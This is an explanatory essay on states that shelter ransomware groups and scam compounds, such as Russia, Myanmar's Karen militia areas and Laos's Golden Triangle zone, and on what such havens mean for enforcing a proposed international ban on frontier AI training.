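# Criminal safe havens tolerated by states, and what they imply for a ban on frontier AI training

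## What is a criminal safe haven, and why would it matter to an AI prohibition?

A criminal safe haven is territory where people who commit crimes against victims abroad face little risk of arrest or extradition. Several of today's havens shelter online criminals, who never have to go near their victims. Ransomware groups work from Russia, using malicious software to lock or steal victims' data and then demanding payment. Myanmar and Cambodia have scam compounds, which are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. An international ban on training the most powerful AI systems would face the same problem, because someone could train such a system where nobody enforces the ban.

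In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, with creating and running LockBit, at its height one of the world's most active ransomware operations. The US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. It had few other options, because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of citizens. In July 2026 the US again combined charges with a reward, this time over attacks on critical infrastructure, as iTnews reported in *US unseals charges, offers reward for info on alleged Russian hackers*. A state is a criminal safe haven when it refuses to extradite suspects and does not seriously prosecute them itself. Many states, including France and Brazil, will not extradite their own citizens to the US, but that alone does not make them havens, because their own prosecutors can take the case.

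KK Park, on the Myanmar bank of the Moei river opposite Thailand, grew into one of the region's largest scam compounds in an area that a Karen militia controls and polices. For most of the time the compound operated, Myanmar's ordinary police had no authority there, so they could not have enforced even a well-founded foreign warrant.

The two host states fail to stop the crime for different reasons, though victims lose their money in both cases. A host state is the state in whose recognised territory the criminals operate, whether or not it controls that territory. *Complicity* means the host state could stop the activity but chooses to tolerate, protect or use it. *Incapacity* means it lacks the control, skill or money to stop the activity, even if it wants to. *Capture* is the mixed case, in which officials or local elites who profit from the activity prevent the state from acting.

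A rough way to distinguish complicity, incapacity and capture is to imagine that the head of government sincerely orders the place shut. If the state is complicit, it shuts. If the state is incapable, it stays open because no force that obeys the government can get in. If the state is captured, officials fail to pass the order down, or someone warns the compound a day before the raid. Real cases don't always fit one category. The militia around KK Park was for years formally a border force of Myanmar's own army, so it is doubtful that the state could not reach the compound. A government can also be complicit in one province and incapable in the next.

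A safe haven protects criminals only while they stay in it. Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh citizen, who appeared in federal court in Tennessee in November 2026 over an alleged ransomware conspiracy against American hospitals and schools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). The Moscow Times (2026), in *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June*, counted three Russians extradited in about three months. But Eckel, in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, calls the detention of Russian hackers abroad relatively rare these days, and thinks that the man in his story, a former employee of Russia's security service, was careless.

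### What an AI prohibition would ban

An AI prohibition is an international agreement that bans AI training above a set scale. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a full draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles, published with commentary, are meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues believe that developers cannot yet make such a system pursue the goals they intend, and that a system with other goals would plausibly cause human extinction. The halt might last decades.

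The draft limits computation using two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of that arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total number of FLOPs measures the scale of a training run. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. That is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

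| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques from an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

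The ban starts well below the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released to the public by 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By MIRI's count, some 30 models had passed 10^25 by then. Scher and colleagues set the line low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they would rather stop too early than too late.

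A limit on hardware backs up the limit on training. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a number that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the coalition monitors. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. Sixteen H100s, running in a faster 8-bit format at half their theoretical speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A thousand H100s, which would cost some $31 million at the same price, would reach 10^24 in twelve days. The figure of 16 is a judgement call. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk from August 2025, used a limit of eight.

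None of these limits would stay safe on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for two years, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train at the start would take about a ninth as much, and the sixteen permitted chips could train it in under three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train. Scher concedes in the talk that verifying the research ban looks hard, and calls it one of the plan's weak points.

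The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Other states would join under economic pressure or to get access to AI chips, which non-members could not lawfully own in dangerous quantities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the thresholds but has a council of fifteen, with a seat for each permanent member of the UN Security Council. Under this version, Russia would help govern the ban while ransomware groups worked from its cities. It could not veto an inspection alone, because a majority would be enough to approve one. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to an inspection.

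### Why it would have to hold everywhere

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Article I therefore requires each party to prevent prohibited development within its borders, and at least not to impede reasonable measures against it in states outside the agreement.

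If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a ban would fail for everyone if a single developer anywhere succeeded in building it. The control of nuclear weapons has not had to meet so strict a standard. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet most observers still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Policing isn't held to that standard either, and an operation that halved ransomware attacks would be a great success. A training run slightly over the threshold would produce nothing like superintelligence, and a criminal group would more likely want a model for fraud or hacking. But Article II of the draft treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

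Scher and colleagues give two examples of threat actors that could make the agreement fail: countries outside it, and covert state-backed projects in countries inside it. A private group in a haven fits neither description, and it may be running chips in a country that signed the agreement in good faith and has no AI project of its own. Article XII does cover such a group, since it permits sanctions, and force as a last resort, and applies to a "State or other actor". But finding private clusters depends mostly on the host country. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate sites from outside the country if they have at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller sites, they rely on domestic authorities to compel owners to report their chips, search sales records, interview technicians and run sting operations against smugglers.

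All of those tools require police who are willing and able to use them. In his talk, Scher rests part of his hope on people being "usually law abiding", and on companies that obey the law or employ someone who will report them. That is a fair assumption about a cloud provider in Oregon but a poor one about KK Park. The draft comes closest to addressing incapacity in an appendix, which notes that countries may enlist outside help to find clusters on their territory, but a complicit host would not ask for help.

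### Objections and the state of policy

Many people reject a prohibition for reasons unrelated to havens. Some doubt that the danger is great enough. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but most did not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and slow its rivals. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers to build defensive technology early. OpenAI's former Superalignment team and Anthropic's Alignment Science team have worked on having AI do the safety research itself, which might make a short pause enough. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and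 audit; if so, the case for an outright ban is weaker. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will outpace any defence, and that trusting AI to solve the safety problem gambles with everyone's life. They accept that a ban would forgo real benefits, give up the American lead and create openings for authoritarian abuse, though they expect worse abuse without it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose raised the objection closest to the subject of havens, predicting in 2023 that a pause would lead to illegal laboratories that used hardware in countries outside it and took less care over safety than the legal ones had.

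As of December 2026, no agreement of this kind exists. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote that the political will for it was missing. MIRI responds that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and that the text of an agreement should be ready when it does.

In September 2026, US lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But the bill is a national measure, and an American department could not inspect a building in Myanmar. On the same day, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

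Most of the diplomatic effort is going into something milder than a ban. Technology executives pressed the United Nations to act that month, and world leaders there spoke of reining in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group, welcomed the calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" and asked for practical solutions. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent legal work on regulating AI across borders. An agreement to slow development under outside supervision would still need someone to supervise developers who don't volunteer, so it would have some of the same problems with havens as a ban.

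Suppose the United States and China sign a prohibition and most of the world follows. A year later, a thousand chips are training an AI model in a warehouse that the local police do not enter. Threatening the government does little good if it is unable to enter. If it is protecting the people inside, funding and instructing its police may end up helping those people. The training run is equally dangerous in both cases and may be over in twelve days. Does the choice of a legitimate response depend on whether the host state is unwilling or unable to act?

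## How does Russia shelter ransomware groups?

Most ransomware attacks involve several criminal businesses that sell to one another. In the usual arrangement, *ransomware as a service*, one group writes the malicious software and rents it to other criminals. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) shows how Conti, a Russian-speaking group, divided its money and jobs. Conti ranked among the top three ransomware groups in 2020 and 2021 by number of victims and volume of ransoms.

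### How the business works

The developers write and maintain the software. They also run the site where victims pay and a public "leak site" where they threaten to publish stolen files. Most of them draw salaries. Conti's salaried staff varied from 65 to more than 100 people, according to The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*. The Intercept (2022) reported that they worked a five-day week, were paid twice a month and had physical offices. Some of the staff did not know they worked for a criminal enterprise.

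An attack often starts with an access seller, who gets into a company's network with a stolen password or a deceptive email and sells that access. The buyer is usually an affiliate, a criminal who rents the ransomware from its developers and works on commission. The affiliate spreads through the network, copies valuable files, runs the ransomware to lock the originals, and negotiates with the victim through a control panel that the developers supply.

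Victims pay in cryptocurrency, and the developers and the affiliate often split the money immediately. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received ransoms for Conti and found an exact percentage split at 17 of them. Conti's share ranged from 5 to 40 per cent and was most often 20 per cent. One victim's payment of 22 bitcoin was split 25 to 75, which presumably left the affiliate with 16.5 bitcoin.

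Hosting firms and money launderers also support the attackers. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that Western governments have sanctioned Media Land and ML.Cloud, which they accuse of leasing servers to ransomware groups. Money launderers turn the attackers' cryptocurrency into cash. The US government alleges that three services belonging to one Russian, Sergei Ivanov, laundered more than a billion dollars from various online crimes.

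Some people in this chain don't need a haven. One regular in Conti's chat rooms appeared to live in Australia, and another member was a 55-year-old Latvian woman. A group can replace an affiliate who gets arrested abroad more easily than it can replace its developers, managers and launderers, who gain most from living where the police leave them alone.

The profits are large. Gray and colleagues traced $104 million of income to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk, against $31 million of expenses. The income figure includes only the payments they could identify. The cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021 alone. Victims can lose far more than the attackers demand. When Conti locked data on 85,000 computers in Ireland's public health service in May 2021, it demanded $20 million. Ireland refused to pay, and the recovery was expected to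 cost 100 million euros.

### The bargain with the state

Russia does not extradite its citizens, so only Russian police can arrest them at home. They seldom do. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Sherman, 2024) attributes this to an unspoken "social contract" between hackers and the Kremlin. Under this contract, hackers are expected to aim mainly at foreign targets, avoid undermining the Kremlin's geopolitical goals, and respond to government requests.

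Developers build the rule about targets into their software. Most Russian malware avoids computers set to Russian, and REvil, another large ransomware group, added this feature to its own code. Developers also impose the rule on affiliates, whom they have long forbidden to attack former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States. Since May 2024 they have also put the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, off limits, according to *Dark Covenant 3.0*, an October 2025 report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence. These rules don't prove that the gangs have an agreement with anyone in government, because a gang that simply feared the local police would also leave local victims alone.

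Hackers also pay for protection, and the best-documented bribe comes from the city of Perm. Grigory Tsaregorodtsev ran a counterintelligence department there for the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. In 2016 he discovered six hackers who sold stolen American payment card data, asked them for money, and took $1.7 million. In February 2022 the computer crime unit of the interior ministry, which is separate from the FSB, arrested the six anyway, and they informed on him. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud rather than bribery because he had failed to deliver the protection he sold. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

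### Favours for the intelligence services

Evidence that hackers work for the state is scarcer. Much of it comes from Conti's chat logs, which were leaked in February 2022, reportedly by a Ukrainian security researcher, after Conti declared its "full support" for the Russian government during the invasion of Ukraine. The logs contain more than 168,000 messages from one chat server alone, going back to mid-2020. They are probably genuine, because gaps in them match periods when police had disrupted the group, and the payment addresses in them are consistent with those researchers had already linked to Conti.

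In April 2021 a member with the username Mango told a colleague, Professor, that a contact had got into the email of a journalist at Bellingcat, an investigative group that had looked into the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Mango pasted in some of the contact's messages, one of which read "NAVALNI FSB". Bellingcat's director later said he received a tip in 2021 that a cybercrime group was hacking a contributor on FSB orders. The two accounts fit together well, but the tip was anonymous, and "NAVALNI FSB" might only describe what was in the files rather than who ordered the hack.

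Conti members also sometimes did volunteer work at the request of one of two "offices", according to Fokker and Tologonov (2022), who studied the logs for the security company Trellix. Professor mentioned "paying" contacts in the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, who wanted material about COVID-19. Recorded Future could not tell whether he was their informant or was bribing them to avoid arrest. Computing's *Whistleblower unmasks ransomware leaders* reported that German police have identified Conti's leader, who used the name Stern, as Vitaly Kovalev. The claim that Kovalev has ties to the FSB rests partly on a remark by another criminal in a different set of leaked chats. The Intercept, which read the last month of Conti's logs closely, thought the group was independent and had no formal ties to the government. The logs are good evidence that some members did favours for Russian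 intelligence, but they do not show that intelligence officers ran Conti.

The allegations against Evil Corp go further. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) set them out in *Evil Corp* (2024), a short history of the group. Maksim Yakubets founded it in Moscow as something like a family firm, with his father, his brother and two cousins. It extorted $300 million from victims around the world. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, is a former senior officer of Vympel, a secretive FSB unit, and helped the group build relationships with intelligence officials. According to the NCA, Russian intelligence services tasked Evil Corp before 2019 with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. After the United States charged and sanctioned members in December 2019, Benderskiy gave senior members security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

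American officials had already alleged in 2019 that Yakubets had worked for the FSB since 2017 and was getting a licence to handle classified information, according to Fortune (2021). In April 2021, the U.S. Department of the Treasury stated in *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) that the FSB "cultivates and co-opts criminal hackers", and gave Evil Corp as an example. Russia's embassy in London did not respond when journalists asked about the British allegations, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

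The British and American accounts agree but are not independent, because the NCA supported the American operation of 2019. The Treasury's claim is a single sentence in a long sanctions announcement. The NCA does not identify any attack that it thinks the services ordered, and it relies partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The family tie is more concrete, and it would explain much of the protection even if nobody had given Evil Corp an order.

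### From orders to tolerance

The National Crime Agency treats Evil Corp as an exception. According to *Cybercrime*, the agency's public summary of the threat, Russian-language groups carry out most high-profile cyberattacks on the UK. Some have links with the Russian state, but in most cases it is "highly likely" that these links amount only to tolerance.

In March 2026 Chatham House, a British think tank, mapped Russia's cyber proxies, meaning outsiders whose hacking serves the state. Russian intelligence closely directs some of them. The state tolerates criminal groups and politically motivated "hacktivists" to varying degrees. Hosting firms, cryptocurrency services and other commercial suppliers may have no direct relationship with the state and sell to whoever pays. A group's relationship with the state can change from one operation to the next. A gang might extort a hospital for profit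 one month and disrupt a Ukrainian company for political reasons another month, and only the second attack would serve the state's aims.

If the NCA is right, Evil Corp before 2019 would belong near the directed end of this map. Conti would belong mostly among the tolerated criminals, though it occasionally did jobs for the services. Chatham House warns that public evidence often shows only that a group's actions suit Russia, not that Russia asked for them. It also warns that many incidents never become public, so Russia may have asked for more than outsiders can see.

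### What happened to REvil

The REvil case is the best test of what the Russian state can do when it wants to. In 2021 REvil broke into the servers of Kaseya, a Florida software provider, and used them to spread ransomware to thousands of companies around the world. President Joe Biden called President Vladimir Putin and urged him to act against such criminals. According to Security Affairs, a US request linking the group's leader to attacks on foreign technology firms prompted Russia to investigate.

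In January 2022 Russian officers raided addresses across the country and detained 14 suspected members of REvil. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the case largely dropped out of the news. Conti members who discussed the raids believed the authorities had taken only REvil's lowest-ranking people, who cashed out the money. This was gossip, but as fellow criminals they were well placed to know.

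Only eight of the 14 came to trial. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in a penal colony for hacking and money laundering, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. In June 2025 the other four received five years each but were freed because the court counted the time they had already spent in detention. The court also confiscated three luxury cars and more than $1.1 million. These four were convicted of trading in payment card data stolen mostly from Americans, and the case did not concern REvil's ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

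Recorded Future wrongly reported that the courts handed out suspended sentences in this episode. The Record, its own news service, reported prison terms for all eight men. Those released in 2025 had spent more than three years in detention, which is a real punishment, though a light one by American standards. In 2026 an American court sentenced Maksim Silnikov, who created the Ransom Cartel ransomware, to 16 years (Antipov 2026, *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома*, "He fled Spain but didn't make it home").

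### The thesis of "controlled impunity"

Recorded Future argues that Russia has moved since 2023 from passively tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. It calls the result "controlled impunity", meaning that the authorities sacrifice criminals who have become embarrassing or are of little use, and shield those who are valuable to the state. Its main evidence is what Russia did after May 2024, when Western police began Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware groups and their suppliers.

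| Target | Role | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptex and UAPS, run by Sergei Ivanov | Money laundering | Nearly 100 arrests and about $16 million in roubles seized, announced October 2024 |
| Aeza | Hosting | Arrest of the chief executive and a co-founder, April 2025 |
| Fyodor Andreev | Member of Trickbot, the gang behind Conti | Arrest reported by Russian media, July 2024 |
| Vitaly Kovalev and three other Trickbot figures | Leader and members | None that Recorded Future had seen by September 2025 |

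The Cryptex case supports the thesis best. Russian investigators announced their operation about a week after American and European authorities had seized Ivanov's infrastructure. A case against 100 people in several regions takes longer than a week to prepare, so the Russians had probably been watching Ivanov for some time and chose to act when foreign pressure rose. Recorded Future also points to prisoner exchanges. Russia got back two convicted hackers in August 2024, one of them the son of a member of parliament, and in February 2025 it got back Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars. Russia dropped its own criminal case against Vinnik, and he went free on his return.

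The other cases are weaker. Aeza's executives were arrested for allegedly hosting a Russian drug market, a crime that police in most countries would pursue. They were arrested even though Aeza had been of some use to the state by hosting part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign. Andreev belonged to the supposedly protected network, yet he was reportedly arrested two months after Germany put him on a wanted list. Recorded Future interprets short detentions, such as those of some Conti members, as a way to satisfy foreign critics without harming the group. That may be correct, but the theory is hard to refute if arrests count as the state managing the groups and a lack of arrests counts as protection.

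The firm draws on police announcements, Russian court and media reports, leaked chats and its own monitoring of criminal forums. It describes the events as "indicators, not dispositive proof" of what the Russian state wants. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because customers pay it to explain such threats. Outsiders cannot easily check what it collects from closed forums. Its facts about arrests are mostly public and easier to trust than its account of the motives behind them.

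### Policy or corruption?

Much of this could happen without any state policy. Police everywhere give priority to crimes with local victims, and Russian police have little to gain from helping American companies. In 2012 they did arrest eight men who had stolen some $4 million from several dozen banks, but some of those banks were Russian. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) suggests that apparent state tolerance may be "people abusing state authority for private gain". It gives an example from Ukraine, where in 2005 two influential politicians persuaded a judge to throw out the case against Dmitry Golubov, whom the United States wanted for credit card fraud. Ukraine has since become much less safe for cybercriminals. In November 2026 its police arrested four suspects whom they linked to Conti's past activities, according to LeMagIT's *Ransomware : coup de filet contre les anciens de Conti* (2026).

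Sherman takes a position between the two. He accepts that the Kremlin benefits from hackers and expects them to follow certain rules, but he thinks most of the relationships start at lower levels, as criminals look for patrons and officers look for income. Protection then depends on family connections, rivalry between agencies, the usefulness of the work and luck. He thinks the FSB may have abandoned Tsaregorodtsev because he was a minor officer with no political mission, and because defending a man who took money and failed to protect his clients would have hurt the FSB's other protection schemes.

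If Russia shelters criminals as a matter of policy, because they are useful to the state, a rich launderer with nothing to offer the intelligence services should be more likely to be arrested than a poorer hacker who spies for them. If the shelter comes from corruption, the launderer should be safer, because he can pay larger bribes. Ivanov's arrest therefore points to policy rather than corruption, although he may have paid the wrong agency, as the card sellers in Perm did. Evil Corp fits both explanations, because Yakubets had money, a powerful father-in-law and, allegedly, intelligence work. If a group with none of these still operated safely for years, that would suggest neglect.

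The clearest evidence of policy would be written orders from an intelligence service, especially if several groups received them and senior officials knew, but nobody has published any. The treatment of officers who take bribes is also evidence, because a government that wanted to end the protection rackets would prosecute many of them, including those whose clients hadn't turned them in. Tsaregorodtsev's conviction is a rare case, and it happened because his own clients turned him in. One hacker from Lurk, a group whose 21 members went to prison in 2022, had published material alleging that the FSB recruited them to break into the US Democratic Party's systems. The authorities never mentioned the FSB or said they were investigating the claim.

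On the evidence so far, corruption and neglect probably explain most of the everyday protection, while a smaller number of groups are protected because they are useful to the state. Under either explanation, Russia could still act against them. The REvil raids come close to testing what happens when the head of government sincerely orders a crackdown, and Putin's officials found and detained 14 people within months of an American appeal. A state that can do this and usually does not is complicit, at least towards groups whose crimes it knows about. Whether it is also legally responsible for their attacks is a separate question. The local protection in Perm looks more like capture, since an officer sold it for his own profit and another agency broke it up.

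Biden could get arrests by appealing to Putin alone, which would not have worked with a government that had no control over its territory. But the arrests depended on Putin continuing to want good relations with Washington, and after Russia invaded Ukraine he had little reason to pursue the remaining suspects.

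## Who controls the places where scam compounds operate?

A ransomware group can work from ordinary offices, as Conti did, provided the police leave it alone. Some scammers also work from single flats or hotels, but a large scam compound needs territory. It may house thousands of workers, many of whom would leave if they could, and someone has to feed them, guard them and keep their computers running day and night. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes compounds of more than 500 acres with armed guards, high walls topped with barbed wire, and their own supermarkets, hair salons, brothels and casinos.

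Many of these towns began with gambling. Loughlin (2025), in *Cracking Southeast Asia's Scam Economy*, traces them to money that left China after Beijing began an anti-corruption campaign in 2012 and restricted online gambling in 2018 and 2019. Investors put it into casinos and property in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines, where officials, tycoons and soldiers could supply land, licences and protection. When the pandemic closed borders and kept tourists away, operators converted casinos and half-finished developments into sites for online fraud.

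The landholder, which may be a state or a militia, usually grants a developer a concession or lease. The developer builds the roads and towers, brings in electricity, hires guards, sets the rules and lets buildings to the gangs. A protector, often the landholder, keeps police and rivals away in return for rent. Together, the developer and the protector do much of what a town government does, including deciding who may enter, who patrols the streets and who gets electricity. The arrangement also lets everyone above the gangs claim to be only a landlord.

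### How large the industry is

The best-known fraud is "pig butchering". A scammer befriends a stranger online, often over months, and persuades them to invest through a fake cryptocurrency platform. The platform shows false profits until the victim has nothing left to put in, and then the scammer disappears.

In July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (McPherson 2026, Reuters). The estimate leaves out American and European victims, and it may include money lost to scammers unconnected to the compounds.

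Estimates of what the gangs earn often go back to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which assembled a group of experts for its report *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024). A USIP working group put worldwide revenue from pig butchering at $63.9 billion in 2023, according to *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The experts may have multiplied a guess at the workforce by a guess at its daily takings, since half a million workers who each took $350 a day, every day of the year, would bring in that amount. OHCHR gives almost the same number, $64 billion, but calls it profit, which would be very different because the gangs have to pay for rent, guards, bribes and money laundering out of their revenue.

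The size of the workforce is uncertain too. In 2023 the UN cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to scam, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. OHCHR now cites a figure of at least 300,000 workers, from 66 countries. It says a better count is difficult partly because governments do not properly screen the people who get out. Satellite images and reports from the ground indicate that 74 per cent of the compounds are in the Mekong region.

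American officials estimate that Americans lost $10 billion to scams from Southeast Asia in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Marks 66% Jump in Scam Losses From SE Asia*. That implies about $6 billion in 2023, but four months earlier the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations* had put that year's losses at $3.5 billion. The FBI counts complaints instead. Weatherby, of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, cites $5.8 billion in reported losses from cryptocurrency investment schemes in 2024. Complaints leave out victims who never come forward, and victims often don't know which country the scammer was in. These figures suggest an industry worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but none is precise.

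### Shwe Kokko and KK Park

The same Karen militia controls Shwe Kokko, north of the border town of Myawaddy, and KK Park, south of it. Formerly the Karen Border Guard Force, the militia renamed itself the Karen National Army in 2024 but kept cooperating with Myanmar's army. Stratsea's *KNU, Scam Centres and an Uneasy Alliance* (2025) puts its strength at 7,000 men, while the US-ASEAN Business Council cites reports of more than 10,000.

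In Shwe Kokko the militia also owns, through a firm of its own, 20 per cent of Yatai, the company that built the main complex. Yatai is a joint venture between the militia and She Zhijiang, a Chinese businessman who had acquired Cambodian citizenship, and a militia colonel sits on its board. These details come from *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) by Justice For Myanmar, an activist group that wants the army dismantled. The ownership of KK Park is less clear, but survivors have said the soldiers guarding it wore the militia's insignia.

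The militia earns money by leasing land, selling electricity and providing guards, according to the U.S. Treasury. USIP estimated that Shwe Kokko made $192 million a year in profit, half of which went to the army and half to the militia, though outsiders can't easily check that split. "We just lease the land," the militia's deputy commander, Naing Maung Zaw, said in response to American sanctions, as quoted in IntelliNews' *US sanctions Karen National Army leader, two sons over cyber scams*. But the militia also owns part of the development company, supplies the power and provides the guards, so it would find it hard not to know what its tenants do.

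The central government had some power over these places. Construction at one of them stopped after Myanmar's last elected government began investigating Yatai in 2020. Weeks before the army seized power in February 2021, the militia reportedly agreed to lead military operations in the area if it could carry on its business, and construction then resumed. Electricity ministry figures obtained by Justice For Myanmar show that the country's total power supply fell by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while supply to Karen State almost tripled, from about 20 to 58 megawatts. Over the same period, the compounds grew brighter at night and residential areas grew darker. The figures don't show who used the extra power, but they suggest that the government wasn't trying to cut off the compounds' power.

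The army also had a reason not to press the militia. In April 2024 resistance forces captured Myawaddy, and the militia played a major part in returning it to army control. Loughlin says the militia acts autonomously in practice, whatever its formal status. The army might therefore have lost an ally in the middle of a civil war if it had ordered Shwe Kokko shut. That risk constrained the army, but it is different from being unable to reach the place, and the army appears to have been paid for its tolerance.

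In 2023 the military government's embassy in Thailand asked the Thais to cut the electricity to both sites. The request was odd because the militia that held the land was the government's own ally. The generals may have had no better way to pressure the militia, or they may have wanted someone else to take the blame.

The militia's protection doesn't depend on one piece of land. In May 2024 it announced that foreigners would have to leave Shwe Kokko by the end of October. In *South for the winter*, a militia member told Naw Betty Han that his unit had escorted Chinese "businesspeople" to Payathonesu, a border town farther south, and that army checkpoints let them through without inspection. He had heard that the militias received 100,000 baht, nearly $3,000, for each business owner and 30,000 baht for each worker. In Payathonesu, a member of a smaller militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent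 Army, rented a family's plot in his own name for a Chinese tenant.

In September 2026, the Karen National Army was escorting scam operators out of Shwe Kokko every day to a new complex on land it had bought in 2023, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The move followed demolitions at Shwe Kokko and KK Park, though how serious those were is disputed. The militia built the new complex in an area where the Karen National Union, a rebel group at war with Myanmar's army, operates and had banned scam facilities. Karen News' *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes* (2026) reported that shelling and drone attacks south of Myawaddy drove other operators deeper into the territory of the DKBA, a smaller militia.

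### The Golden Triangle zone

In Laos, the state leased out the land rather than losing it to rebels or a militia. The Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, an area exempt from many national business rules, lies on the Mekong river opposite Thailand. The Kings Romans Group, a company registered in Hong Kong, has run the zone since 2007 on a 99-year lease. Zhao Wei, the Chinese casino operator who founded the company, chairs the zone. The Lao government owns a share of the zone, initially reported as 20 per cent.

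The fullest description comes from *Transnational Crime and Geopolitical Contestation along the Mekong* (2023), by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. Its researchers spent two days in the zone in March 2023 and found more than twenty hotels, as well as schools, hospitals and water treatment works. Nearly every business wanted Chinese yuan instead of Lao kip. Residents said 70,000 Chinese nationals lived and worked there. Some scam offices had no bars on the windows, reportedly because the staff were paid and had come willingly. But the researchers also saw four towers with barred windows behind razor wire, where guards searched vehicles as they left. Local people said the workers inside were prisoners.

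The zone has a private police force, called a "public security bureau" after its Chinese model, and Lao police reportedly need permission to enter. In Radio Free Asia's *Lao authorities seem powerless to stop crime in Golden Triangle economic zone*, a Lao police official said serious cases go to higher authorities inside the zone. Zhao's company also took a majority stake in a nearby river port and agreed with the government to build an airport. A source in Radio Free Asia's *New airport, Mekong port in Laos could divert revenue to China* said Lao police were sometimes present in those places but had no right to inspect anything.

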